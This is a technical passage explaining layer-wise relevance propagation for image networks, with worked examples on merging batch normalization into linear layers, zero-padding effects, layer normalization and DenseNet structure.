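# Canonizing batch normalization, residual connections and pooling for layer-wise relevance propagation

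## How layer-wise relevance propagation works and why a network's layout changes its result

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains one output of a neural network in terms of its input values. If an image classifier gives a photograph a high score for the class "lighthouse", LRP divides that score among the pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance, which is positive if the pixel raised the score and negative if it lowered it. The shares form a heatmap of the photograph. Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015, and researchers have since adapted it to recurrent networks, graph networks and Transformers.

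Much of LRP's practical appeal is its speed, since it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. On VGG-16, a plain stack of convolutional layers, the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports 204 explanations per second for LRP, compared with 5.8 for Integrated Gradients and 2.4 for occlusion. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's gradient over a series of inputs, while occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and runs the network again for each patch.

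Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs a rule for every kind of layer. The established rules suit networks that alternate weighted sums, activation functions and pooling, but many image networks also contain batch normalization and skip connections, which fit those rules badly. Before LRP is applied, canonization rewrites such a network into one that computes the same function using parts that fit the rules. This can change the explanation because LRP's result depends on a network's layout as well as the function it computes.

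### One pass forward, one pass back

Most of the arithmetic in an image network happens in linear layers, a term that here covers fully connected layers and convolutional layers (where the same small set of weights slides across the image). A neuron $k$ in a linear layer takes the activations $a_j$ of the neurons below it, multiplies each by a weight $w_{jk}$, and adds the products and a constant, the bias $b_k$:

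$$z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$$

An activation function follows, usually ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

The backward pass starts from the score under explanation. Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, take the raw class score, before the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities. The whole score counts as the relevance of the output neuron. Each neuron $k$ then passes its relevance $R_k$ down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed to $z_k$:

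$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k} R_k$$

This is the basic rule, LRP-0. The fraction is neuron $j$'s share of $z_k$, and the sum runs over all the neurons that $j$ feeds. Relevance goes through activation functions unchanged, which is called pass-through. A neuron that ReLU has set to zero contributed nothing to the next layer, so it has no relevance to pass down. The procedure repeats layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

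LRP's designers wanted the relevance leaving a layer to sum to the relevance that entered it, $\sum_j R_j = \sum_k R_k$. This property is called conservation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* likens it to Kirchhoff's laws, where the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it. If every layer conserves relevance, the pixels' relevances add up to the class score.

The bias also contributes to $z_k$, so a share $b_k/z_k$ of the relevance belongs to it rather than to any pixel. One can keep the bias in the denominator and accept that the pixels no longer sum to the score, or drop it so that the inputs divide all the relevance among themselves. Papers differ on this choice. The 2020 review counts the bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, sum over the inputs alone.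 An engineering paper, *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022), gives a formula without the bias, but its code divides by the layer's full output, which would include any bias the layer has. Guillemot and colleagues repeat earlier advice that biases should be zero or negative, and add positive biases to the denominator as neurons. The choice can determine whether two equivalent networks get the same explanation.

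### Four rules on one neuron

For example, an output neuron with inputs $a = (2, 1)$, weights $(3, -2)$ and bias 1 has contributions of 6, −2 and 1, so $z = 5$. Because it is the output neuron, its relevance is also 5. LRP-0 assigns 6 to the first input and −2 to the second, and leaves 1 with the bias.

LRP-0 behaves badly when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. Change the second weight to −6.9 and $z$ falls to 0.1. If 5 units of relevance now arrive from above (inside a network, a neuron's relevance need not equal its activation), the first input gets 300 and the second −345. The epsilon rule damps this by adding a small positive number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator:

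$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)} R_k$$

Some relevance disappears into $\varepsilon$, so conservation becomes approximate.

The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Write $w^+$ for a weight with negative values replaced by zero, and treat the bias the same way:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+) + b_k + \gamma b_k^+} R_k$$

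With $\gamma = 0$ this is LRP-0. As $\gamma$ grows without limit it turns into the positive-only rule, which papers also call z-plus or alpha-1-beta-0. For activations that are never negative, as after a ReLU, it is:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+ + b_k^+} R_k$$

For the neuron above, with $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ set to 1 to make their effect visible, the four rules divide the 5 units as follows.

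| Rule | First input | Second input | Bias | Lost to $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Epsilon | 5 | −1.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gamma | 5 | −0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Positive-only | 4.29 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

Practitioners seldom use the same rule for every layer. The 2020 review recommends the gamma rule for the convolutions near the input and the epsilon rule or LRP-0 for other layers. Such an assignment of rules to layers by type or position is called a composite.

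### One function, two explanations

Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed that an explanation method should give the same explanation for such networks, and called this requirement implementation invariance. They reasoned that a network often has more parameters than its function needs, so training may reach either of two equivalent sets of weights depending only on the random starting point, and it would be odd for the explanation to change with it.

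The gradient of a network's output with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel changes, so it depends only on the function the network computes. Software computes the gradient layer by layer with the chain rule, which gives the same answer however the function is split into layers. LRP replaces the derivatives in that chain with ratios of finite quantities, for which the chain rule does not generally hold, so its result can depend on the network's layout.

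Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of small networks as a counterexample:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$
$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The only difference is where the 1 comes off, after the inner ReLU in $f$ and before it in $g$. When $x_1$ is at least 1 this makes no difference, and when $x_1$ is below 1 both networks output zero. At the input (3, 1) both output 1. Working the rules through by hand gives these relevances for $(x_1, x_2)$:

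| Method | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| LRP-0, bias left out of the denominator | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP-0, bias counted | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, bias counted | (1.5, −0.25) | (1.6, −0.33) |

In the second row, the final neuron of $f$ receives contributions of 3 and −1, which sum to 2, so LRP-0 splits the single unit of relevance into 3/2 and −1/2. In $g$, the contributions are 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so the split is 2 and −1.

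The result in the third row follows from the LRP-0 formula. Each neuron's relevance can be written as its activation times a factor, $R_k = a_k c_k$. For a neuron that ReLU leaves on, $a_k$ equals $z_k$, so the two cancel in the formula, leaving $c_j = \sum_k w_{jk} c_k$, summed over the neurons that are on. This is the chain rule, so in a ReLU network, LRP-0 with the bias counted equals the gradient multiplied by the input and, like the gradient, does not depend on layout. Layout starts to matter once a rule drops the bias or treats positive and negative contributions differently. The rules that people favour for convolutional layers deliberately treat positive and negative contributions differently.

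Under the positive-only rule, changing a network's layout without changing its function can shift most of the relevance to an input that does not affect the output. Suppose the output is $y = x_1$, with $x_1 = 1$, and a second input $x_2 = 5$ is unused. Two neurons that both copy $x_2$ are then added, one feeding the output with weight +1 and the other with weight −1. Their contributions cancel, so the function stays the same. But the positive-only rule ignores the negative contribution, leaving positive contributions of 1 from $x_1$ and 5 from $x_2$, so $x_2$ receives five sixths of the relevance. The appendix to *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes the same trick in a full image classifier, where two extra neurons collect the activations from image regions with no connection to the class score. Most of the relevance moved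 to those regions.

The problem also arises with products. You et al. consider the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at the values 2, 3 and 4, under a rule that splits relevance equally between two factors. The output of 24 is divided into 6, 6 and 12 when the product is computed as $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, but into 12, 6 and 6 when it is computed as $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, even though the gradients are the same.

The gradient is also flawed as an explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. They say LRP avoids this failure, but that seems to overstate what LRP-0 does. When the bias is counted, LRP-0 also gives $x$ no relevance at $x = 2$, because the inner ReLU is off and the whole output comes from the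 bias.

### Testing an explanation by altering the image

If two layouts of the same function produce different heatmaps, researchers may want to know which is more faithful, meaning closer to what the output depends on. They have no true explanation of a large network to compare against, so they test each heatmap by altering the image. They rank the pixels or regions by relevance, remove or overwrite them starting with the most relevant, and record the class score after each step. The score should fall quickly if the ranking is faithful.

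The area over the perturbation curve (AoPC) is the average drop in the score, measured from its starting value, as regions are removed in ranked order. A higher AoPC indicates a better ranking. If a score of 10 falls to 6, 3 and 1 as three regions are removed, the drops are 4, 7 and 9, and their average is 6.7. A worse ranking of the same regions might give scores of 9, 7 and 1, for an average drop of 4.3. Some definitions also include the starting point, where the drop is zero, in the average.

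The insertion-deletion score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. The deletion test removes the top-ranked pixels from the image first, and a small area under the curve of the network's score is good. The insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, and a large area is good.

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out a weakness in these tests. An image with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Filling the holes with plausible surroundings helps only partly. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* filled them in its experiments, where Integrated Gradients produced by far the steepest initial fall. After 10% of the pixels had been removed from a photograph of a dog, most of the score was gone, yet the dog looked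 almost intact. The method had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive but missed most of the pattern that makes up the dog. Different tests can also disagree. You and colleagues compared two LRP variants for Transformers and found that the one that scored worse on insertion and deletion agreed better with the effect of removing single features. A gain on only one of these scores is therefore fairly weak evidence of a better explanation.

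The same review found that LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, a network with skip connections. It attributes the difference to VGG-16's use of standard pooling, a more explicit structure that it says propagates relevance better than the strided convolutions ResNet-50 uses to shrink its feature maps. But the two networks also compute different functions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of layout.

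### Canonization

Canonization replaces a network $f$ with a network $g$ that lacks the parts the LRP rules do not fit, such that $g(x) = f(x)$ for every input $x$. Only the explanation can change. *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) describes the procedure as exploiting LRP's dependence on implementation. Canonization chooses one layout of the kind the rules were designed for, but it does not make LRP implementation invariant. Experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting heatmaps are more faithful.

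Most of the work in applying layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to image networks comes from three components: pooling, skip connections and batch normalization. Pooling replaces each small window of a feature map with its largest value or its average, which makes the map smaller. A skip connection carries a block's input past the block and adds it to, or concatenates it with, later features, so LRP has to divide relevance between two paths on the way back. After training, batch normalization subtracts a stored mean from each feature, divides by a stored standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift.

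Once those four numbers are fixed, batch normalization is a weighted sum with a single input and a bias, so a neighbouring linear layer can absorb it exactly. Before Guillemot and colleagues worked out this absorption for LRP, some researchers had bypassed the batch normalization layer during the backward pass, leaving relevance unchanged.

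## Merging batch normalization into a neighbouring linear layer

During training, batch normalization uses the mean and variance of each feature over the current batch of images, so the output for one image depends on the other images in its batch. The layer also keeps running averages of both statistics. After training, in inference mode, it uses those averages for every image, which makes it a fixed function of its input. Merging requires a fixed function, so the network must be in inference mode first.

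In a convolutional network, all positions in a channel (one of the feature maps that a layer produces) share the same statistics, scale and shift. Let $m$ be the stored mean, $v$ the stored variance, $g$ the learned scale and $h$ the learned shift, with a small constant $\delta$ to prevent division by zero. Papers usually write $\gamma$ for the scale and $\varepsilon$ for the constant, but here those letters already belong to LRP rules. For an incoming value $z$, the layer computes

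$$\mathrm{BN}(z) = g\,\frac{z - m}{\sqrt{v + \delta}} + h = s z + t, \qquad s = \frac{g}{\sqrt{v+\delta}}, \qquad t = h - s m$$

Each channel needs only two numbers, an overall scale $s$ and an overall shift $t$. For example, a channel with a stored mean of 2, a stored variance of 1, a learned scale of −2 and a learned shift of 1 computes $-2(z-2)+1$, which is $-2z+5$ (ignoring $\delta$). The scale can be negative after training, which matters a good deal for LRP.

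### The merged weights and bias

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, derive the merged layer for both orders in which the two layers can occur. VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet apply batch normalization directly after a convolution. Neuron $k$ forms its weighted sum, and the scale and shift of its channel then act on that sum:

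$$s_k\Big(\sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big) + t_k = \sum_j a_j\,(s_k w_{jk}) + (s_k b_k + t_k)$$

The right-hand side is again a weighted sum plus a bias. A single linear layer can therefore replace both layers if its weights and bias are

$$w'_{jk} = s_k w_{jk}, \qquad b'_k = s_k b_k + t_k = s_k (b_k - m_k) + h_k$$

Merging multiplies all the weights that feed neuron $k$ by the same factor, $s_k$. Their relative sizes stay the same, but a negative $s_k$ reverses all their signs.

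Other networks apply batch normalization after the activation function, so that the next linear layer receives normalized values. The scale and shift then belong to the input channel $j$:

$$\sum_j w_{jk}(s_j a_j + t_j) + b_k = \sum_j a_j\,(s_j w_{jk}) + \Big(b_k + \sum_j w_{jk} t_j\Big)$$

This gives

$$w'_{jk} = s_j w_{jk}, \qquad b'_k = b_k + \sum_j w_{jk} t_j$$

Here two weights that feed the same neuron can get different factors, and the new bias collects a shift from every input.

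Sometimes only part of a linear layer's input has gone through batch normalization. Pahde and colleagues encounter this in the Relation Network, which answers questions about images. One of its fully connected layers takes 180 inputs: two sets of 24 image features, two coordinates for each set, and 128 numbers that encode the question. Only the 48 image features are batch-normalized, so the merge rescales the weights on those inputs, adds their shifts to the bias, and leaves the weights on the other 132 inputs unchanged.

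Neither formula applies directly if there is an activation function between batch normalization and the linear layer it should be merged into. DenseNets have this arrangement, so they need an extra step.

### Why zero padding breaks the simple bias formula

Convolutional layers often pad their input with a border of zeros so that the kernel (the small set of sliding weights) can reach past the edge of the map. When batch normalization comes before the convolution, the network adds this padding after normalizing, so the zeros never receive the shift $t$. But the formula for $b'_k$ adds a shift for every weight in the kernel, including weights that lie over padding, so it is correct in the middle of the map but wrong at the edges.

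Pahde and colleagues give an example of this in their appendix. The batch normalization layer adds 1 to every value ($s = 1$, $t = 1$), and the convolution has a 2×2 kernel of ones, no bias, and a border of zeros one cell wide. The input map has the rows (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 5). After normalization, the border enlarges the map to 5×5.

Each output value is the sum of a 2×2 window. In every entry below, the first number comes from the original input and the second from the shift:

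$$\begin{bmatrix} 1+1 & 3+2 & 5+2 & 3+1 \\ 3+2 & 8+4 & 12+4 & 7+2 \\ 5+2 & 12+4 & 16+4 & 9+2 \\ 3+1 & 7+2 & 9+2 & 5+1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The second numbers form the bias the merged layer needs, which is 1 at the corners, 2 along the edges and 4 in the middle. The simple formula gives a bias of 4 everywhere, which is correct only at the four central positions. At the top left corner, the output would be 5 instead of 2.

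Pahde and colleagues propose storing the bias as a map. They fill a feature map with the value $t$ and pass it through the original convolution, including its padding. The result does not depend on the image, so it only needs to be computed once, but a standard convolutional layer does not support a bias that varies with position. If the original padding value $p$ is nonzero, the merged layer must also pad with $p/s$, so that scaling restores the border to $p$.

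One could instead keep a single bias and pad with $-t/s$, the value that batch normalization maps to zero. In the example this value is −1, and the corner output is $-1-1-1+1+4 = 2$, as required. This preserves the function but is a poor choice for LRP, because the border cells now have nonzero activations and can receive relevance even though they lie outside the image.

Guillemot and colleagues give a single bias for the convolutional case, which is exact only without padding. They also describe how to rewrite a convolution as a fully connected layer, for normalizations whose parameters vary by position. Such a layer has a separate bias for each output position, so it could hold the map above, but its weight matrix is enormous for large maps. A 2×2 kernel on a 5×5 map becomes a matrix of 16 rows and 25 columns, and a convolution that keeps a 224×224 map at its size would need about 2.5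 billion entries for each pair of channels. They did not test this conversion.

Padding is not a problem when batch normalization follows the convolution, because the shift is added after the weighted sum, once per output position, whether or not the kernel overlapped the border.

### An example with a negative scale

For example, a neuron with inputs (2, 1), weights (1, −1) and no bias gives $z = 1$. The channel from earlier, which computes $-2z+5$, maps this to 3, which is the relevance to explain.

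Under pass-through, the batch normalization layer passes all 3 units of relevance to $z$. The inputs to the linear layer contribute 2 and −1. The positive-only rule assigns all 3 units to the first input, and LRP-0 assigns 6 to the first and −3 to the second.

Merging produces a layer with weights (−2, 2) and a bias of 5, whose contributions are −4, 2 and 5. The same rules now give different answers, which also depend on the treatment of the bias:

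| Rule | Pass-through | Merged, bias left out | Merged, bias counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (6, −3) | (6, −3) | (−4, 2), and 5 to the bias |
| Positive-only | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 0.86), and 2.14 to the bias |

This function is small enough to check the attributions by setting each input to zero in turn. Zeroing the first input raises the output from 3 to 7, so that input was lowering it. Zeroing the second lowers the output from 3 to 1, so that input was raising it. Pass-through reverses the signs under LRP-0 and credits the wrong input under the positive-only rule. With merging, the positive-only rule credits the correct input in both columns. When the bias is counted, LRP-0 on the merged layer also matches the sizes of the two changes, an increase of 4 and a decrease of 2.

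However, merging does not help LRP-0 at all if the bias is left out of the denominator. The two inputs contribute −4 and 2, which sum to −2, so the rule multiplies both contributions by −1.5 to reach the full relevance of 3. This brings back the wrong signs. The output is positive only because of the shift, and when the shift cannot receive relevance, its effect is attributed to the inputs.

This matters in practice because merging tends to add more to the bias, combining the original bias with the stored mean and the learned shift. Even if researchers follow the earlier advice to keep biases zero or negative, merged biases may be positive, as the value of 5 shows. Pahde and colleagues' formula for the gamma rule has no bias term. In *Bias Also Matters*, Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) observe that attribution methods usually overlook the bias. Its effect is large here, since the second input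 to the same merged neuron receives either 3 or 0.86 depending on how the bias is handled.

### When merging changes nothing

Merging does not always change the explanation. Suppose batch normalization follows the linear layer and all biases stay out of the denominators. Under LRP-0, the share of input $j$ after merging is

$$\frac{a_j s_k w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i s_k w_{ik}} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}$$

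Any nonzero scale cancels, leaving the pass-through result, so the first two entries for LRP-0 in the table agree.

Under the gamma and positive-only rules, a positive scale preserves the sign of every contribution and cancels as before, but a negative scale swaps the positive and negative contributions. Under the epsilon rule, merging has the same effect as replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon/|s_k|$, which is negligible unless the scale is very small or the denominator is close to zero. So if the scales are positive and biases are left out, merging a network of this kind gives practically the same heatmap as using pass-through.

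Merging is also unnecessary if LRP-0 treats batch normalization as a layer of its own and counts every bias. The layer has one input, $z$, which contributes $sz$, and a bias, which contributes $t$. Multiplying its share by the linear layer's share gives

$$\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\cdot\frac{s_k z_k}{s_k z_k + t_k} = \frac{a_j s_k w_{jk}}{s_k z_k + t_k}$$

This is LRP-0 on the merged layer, whatever the sign of the scale. In the example, $z$ receives −2 of the 3 units and the shift receives 5. The linear layer then redistributes the −2 as (−4, 2). The same cancellation works when batch normalization comes before the linear layer, where it also avoids building the bias map for padding. Here again, LRP-0 does not depend on layout when biases are counted.

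Dropping $t_k$ from the denominator makes the second fraction 1, so pass-through is LRP-0 on the batch normalization layer with the shift left out. This is less neutral than "leave the relevance unchanged" suggests. For example, if a channel computes $0.01z + 3$ and $z$ is 1, the inputs account for only 0.01 of the output of 3.01, but pass-through gives them all 3.01.

Pass-through can reverse signs even when the scale is positive. With inputs (1, 2), weights (1, −1) and a channel that computes $z + 3$, the weighted sum $z$ is −1 and the output is 2. Pass-through followed by LRP-0 gives (−2, 4), although the first input raises the output and the second lowers it. Counting the shift gives the correct (1, −2), with 3 for the shift. Merging without the bias would again give (−2, 4). The positive-only rule identifies the right input here with or without merging.

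When batch normalization comes before the linear layer, merging can change the relevances even if the scale is positive and the biases are left out, because the shift alters the activations that the rule uses to divide relevance. Suppose two neurons have activations of 0 and 2 after their ReLU, batch normalization adds 3 to each, and the next layer sums the results to get 8. Passing relevance through batch normalization unchanged gives the neurons 3 and 5, so a neuron that was off receives 3 units. The merged layer has contributions of 0 and 2 and a bias of 6, so it gives the neurons 0 and 2 if the bias receives a share of the relevance, and 0 and 8 if it does not. Batch normalization can also make the output of a ReLU negative, in which case the usual formula for the positive-only rule no longer applies. Merging avoids this because the linear layer then receives the ReLU's outputs directly,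 and these are never negative.

Software can introduce a different kind of error. Many implementations of LRP reuse the code that computes gradients and replace the gradient with a relevance rule at chosen layers. If nobody assigns a rule to batch normalization, the gradient code multiplies the incoming relevance by the layer's slope, $s$. This would be correct for the factor $c$ in $R = ac$, which follows the chain rule, but not for the relevance $R$. In the example with the negative scale, 3 units become −6, and LRP-0 then gives (−12, 6). The total no longer matches the output, and the error compounds with depth, since ten layers with a scale of 2 would multiply the relevance by 1,024. The documentation page *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* for Zennit, a PyTorch library that implements LRP, lists a rule named Pass that prevents this error by leaving the incoming value unchanged.

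To catch such errors, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* setting every bias in the model to zero. This makes the network useless for prediction, but the inputs' relevances should then sum to the output. If they don't, the code contains an error.

### Giving batch normalization its own rule

An alternative to merging is to leave the batch normalization layer in place and design an LRP rule for it. In a longer version of their paper, Guillemot and colleagues describe earlier work that compared several LRP rules on three image classifiers, MobileNet, ResNet and DenseNet, and used the comparison to develop a new batch normalization rule intended to perform more robustly across architectures. They also mention proposals that were untested at the time, including treating batch normalization as one linear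 layer or as two.

Implementing batch normalization as one layer or two can change the explanation. For example, suppose the earlier channel $-2z+5$ receives 3 units of relevance at $z = 1$. As one layer, it has contributions of −2 from $z$ and 5 from the shift, so the positive-only rule assigns $z$ no relevance. As two layers, it first subtracts the mean of 2, giving −1, and then multiplies by −2 and adds 1. The second step has contributions of 2 from the centred value and 1 from the shift, so the rule assigns 2 units to the centred value. In the subtraction, $z$ contributes 1 and the mean contributes −2, so $z$ receives both units. LRP-0 with biases counted assigns $z$ −2 units in both cases.

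A separate rule for batch normalization therefore does not remove the dependence on layout, but it does allow the normalization to be treated differently from the original weights. After merging, one rule has to handle both. This is convenient if the rule suits linear layers, and it leaves one fewer decision to justify.

There is an older precedent for special rules. Before batch normalization became common, some image networks used local renormalization, which divides a neuron's activation by a quantity that grows with the activations around it:

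$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\big(1 + b\sum_i x_i^2\big)^c}$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are fixed constants. The divisor changes with the image, so no fixed weights can reproduce this layer. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, compared two ways of handling the divisor. The simpler one treats it as a constant, which sends all of $y_k$'s relevance to $x_k$ (pass-through). Their alternative also gives relevance to the neighbours, which suppress $y_k$ by enlarging the divisor.

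To find the neighbours' shares, they use a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus its slopes there. An expansion around the point where only neuron $k$ is active is no use, because the slopes with respect to the neighbours are zero there. They therefore take the slopes at the actual input, which gives

$$y_k \approx \frac{x_k}{(1 + b x_k^2)^c} - 2bc\sum_{j \neq k}\frac{x_k x_j^2}{\big(1 + b\sum_i x_i^2\big)^{c+1}}$$

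The first term goes to $x_k$ and each term of the sum to one neighbour. With $b = c = 1$, $x_k = 2$ and a single neighbour of value 1, the terms are 0.4 and −0.11. Rescaling them to sum to one gives shares of 1.38 for the neuron and −0.38 for its neighbour. The approximation is loose for such large constants, giving 0.29 when the true output is 0.33.

Binder and colleagues compared the two treatments with a deletion test that replaces pixels with random colours, so a smaller area under the score curve is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the Taylor treatment lowered the area from 37.10 to 35.47 when the other layers used the epsilon rule, and from 56.13 to 53.82 when they used a rule that counts positive contributions double and subtracts the negative ones once. For two larger datasets they report only the change in area from pass-through to Taylor:

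| Rule for the other layers | ImageNet | MIT Places |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule, $\varepsilon = 1$ | −35.84 | −33.13 |
| Epsilon rule, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | −26.84 | −24.59 |
| Epsilon rule, $\varepsilon = 100$ | 8.47 | 5.34 |
| Positive contributions doubled, negative subtracted | 0.29 | −0.39 |
| Positive-only rule | 1.98 | −1.06 |

The Taylor treatment helped a great deal with the two smaller values of $\varepsilon$, which also gave the best heatmaps overall. It made almost no difference with the positive-only rule, and it made the results worse with a very large $\varepsilon$. These results don't show that one treatment of the normalization layer is better regardless of the rule used elsewhere in the network.

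### Why layer normalization cannot be merged

Transformers mostly use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x) + \delta}}$$

It looks like batch normalization, but it computes the mean and variance afresh from each input, both in training and in use. Leaving $\delta$ aside, the activations (1, 3) have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and become (−1, 1). Doubling them to (2, 6) doubles both statistics, so the result is still (−1, 1). A linear layer with fixed weights cannot give the same output whenever its input is doubled, unless it ignores the input.

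Only the division cannot be merged into a linear layer, because its divisor varies with the input and the layer's weights are fixed. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, and the learned scale and shift that usually follow the division can merge into the next linear layer, as they do for batch normalization.

The division also defeats the gradient. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, examine what happens when the gradient multiplied by the input serves as the relevance, and prove that

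$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \Big(1 - \frac{\mathrm{var}(x)}{\mathrm{var}(x) + \delta}\Big)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and $\delta = 0.00001$, only about one hundred-thousandth of the relevance gets through. If scaling all the inputs together leaves the output unchanged, as in the doubling example, the slope in that direction is zero. The sum of gradient times input measures this slope, so LRP-0 in its gradient form does not avoid the loss of relevance in layer normalization, even though it is independent of the layout.

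*XAI for Transformers* replaces the gradient with a rule that treats the divisor as a constant. For the one input under explanation, layer normalization then becomes a linear layer that subtracts the mean and multiplies by a known number. LRP-0 applies as usual, and the number cancels:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \tfrac{1}{N})}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \tfrac{1}{N})} R(y_j)$$

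$N$ is the number of activations that share a mean, and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. For the activations (1, 3), the second output is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = 1$. If that output carries one unit of relevance and the first carries none, the inputs receive −0.5 and 1.5. The only code change is to detach the divisor, so that the software treats it as a constant when it computes gradients. The programmer then multiplies the gradient by the input as before.

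Treating the standard deviation as a constant is still common practice. Arras and colleagues do so in their LRP experiments on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3. LLaMA-3 uses RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. When the divisor is held constant, RMSNorm only scales each activation, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

Holding the divisor constant turns layer normalization into a linear layer, as merging does for batch normalization, but the resulting layer is correct for only one input. Canonization requires a network $g$ that agrees with $f$ everywhere, whereas here each input would need its own $g$. The explanation also omits any effect an activation has through the divisor. In the example with (1, 3), setting the first activation to zero in the frozen layer would raise the second output from 1 to 1.5. In the real layer, the activations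 (0, 3) also have a smaller mean and a larger standard deviation, both 1.5, so the second output stays at 1. The first activation therefore received a relevance of −0.5 even though removing it does not change the second output.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, raise a broader objection to this approach. They agree that it improved explanations considerably, but argue that stopping relevance from flowing through softmax and normalization operations leaves open how best to apply LRP to nonlinear functions. They start from a Taylor expansion of each operation, where the part of the output not explained by the inputs multiplied by their slopes becomes a bias term that absorbs relevance. The result of Ali and colleagues implies that taking the slopes at the actual input of a layer normalization would put nearly the whole output into that bias. A useful rule therefore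 has to use another reference point or hold part of the function fixed.

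## DenseNets: batch normalization before the activation, and concatenated features

A DenseNet is an image classifier in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its part of the network. It places a ReLU between each batch normalization and the next convolution, so the formulas for merging adjacent layers do not apply directly. Pahde and colleagues solve this by swapping the order of the batch normalization and the ReLU, which requires a modified ReLU.

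### Inside a dense block

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) contrasts DenseNet with ResNet. A ResNet block adds its input to its output, whereas a DenseNet layer concatenates the two, stacking its new feature maps on top of the old ones and leaving the old ones unaltered. If $x_0$ is the block's input and $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the feature maps that its layers produce, then

$$x_\ell = H_\ell([x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{\ell-1}])$$

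In the original design, from *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016), $H_\ell$ applies batch normalization, then a ReLU, then a 3×3 convolution. If the block's input has $k_0$ channels and each layer adds $k$, layer $\ell$ receives $k_0 + k(\ell-1)$ channels. For example, with $k_0 = 64$ and $k = 32$, the sixth layer receives 224 channels.

*Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020) describes a longer layer: BN, ReLU, 1×1 convolution, BN, ReLU, 3×3 convolution. The 1×1 convolution combines the channels at each position, usually reducing them to $4k$. In the example, it turns 224 channels into 128, from which the 3×3 convolution computes 32 new ones. The network can only concatenate maps of equal size, so transition layers shrink the maps between blocks.

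Each layer ends with a convolution and no activation, so the features it adds to the stack can be negative.

### Why batch normalization cannot be merged backward

In a ResNet, each batch normalization layer directly follows a convolution whose output goes nowhere else, so the two can be merged. In a dense block, many later layers use the same convolution's output, and each has its own batch normalization. If the convolution outputs 2 for some channel, one later layer might normalize it with $2x - 1$ and get 3, while another uses $-x + 1$ and gets −1. No single set of weights in the convolution can produce both values.

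*Exploiting Nontrivial Connectivity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2017) explains that DenseNets place normalization first and the convolution last so that every layer can scale the same features differently. The normalization could be merged into the convolutions if each later layer had its own copy of every earlier convolution, but a block of 24 layers would need 276 copies for its internal connections alone.

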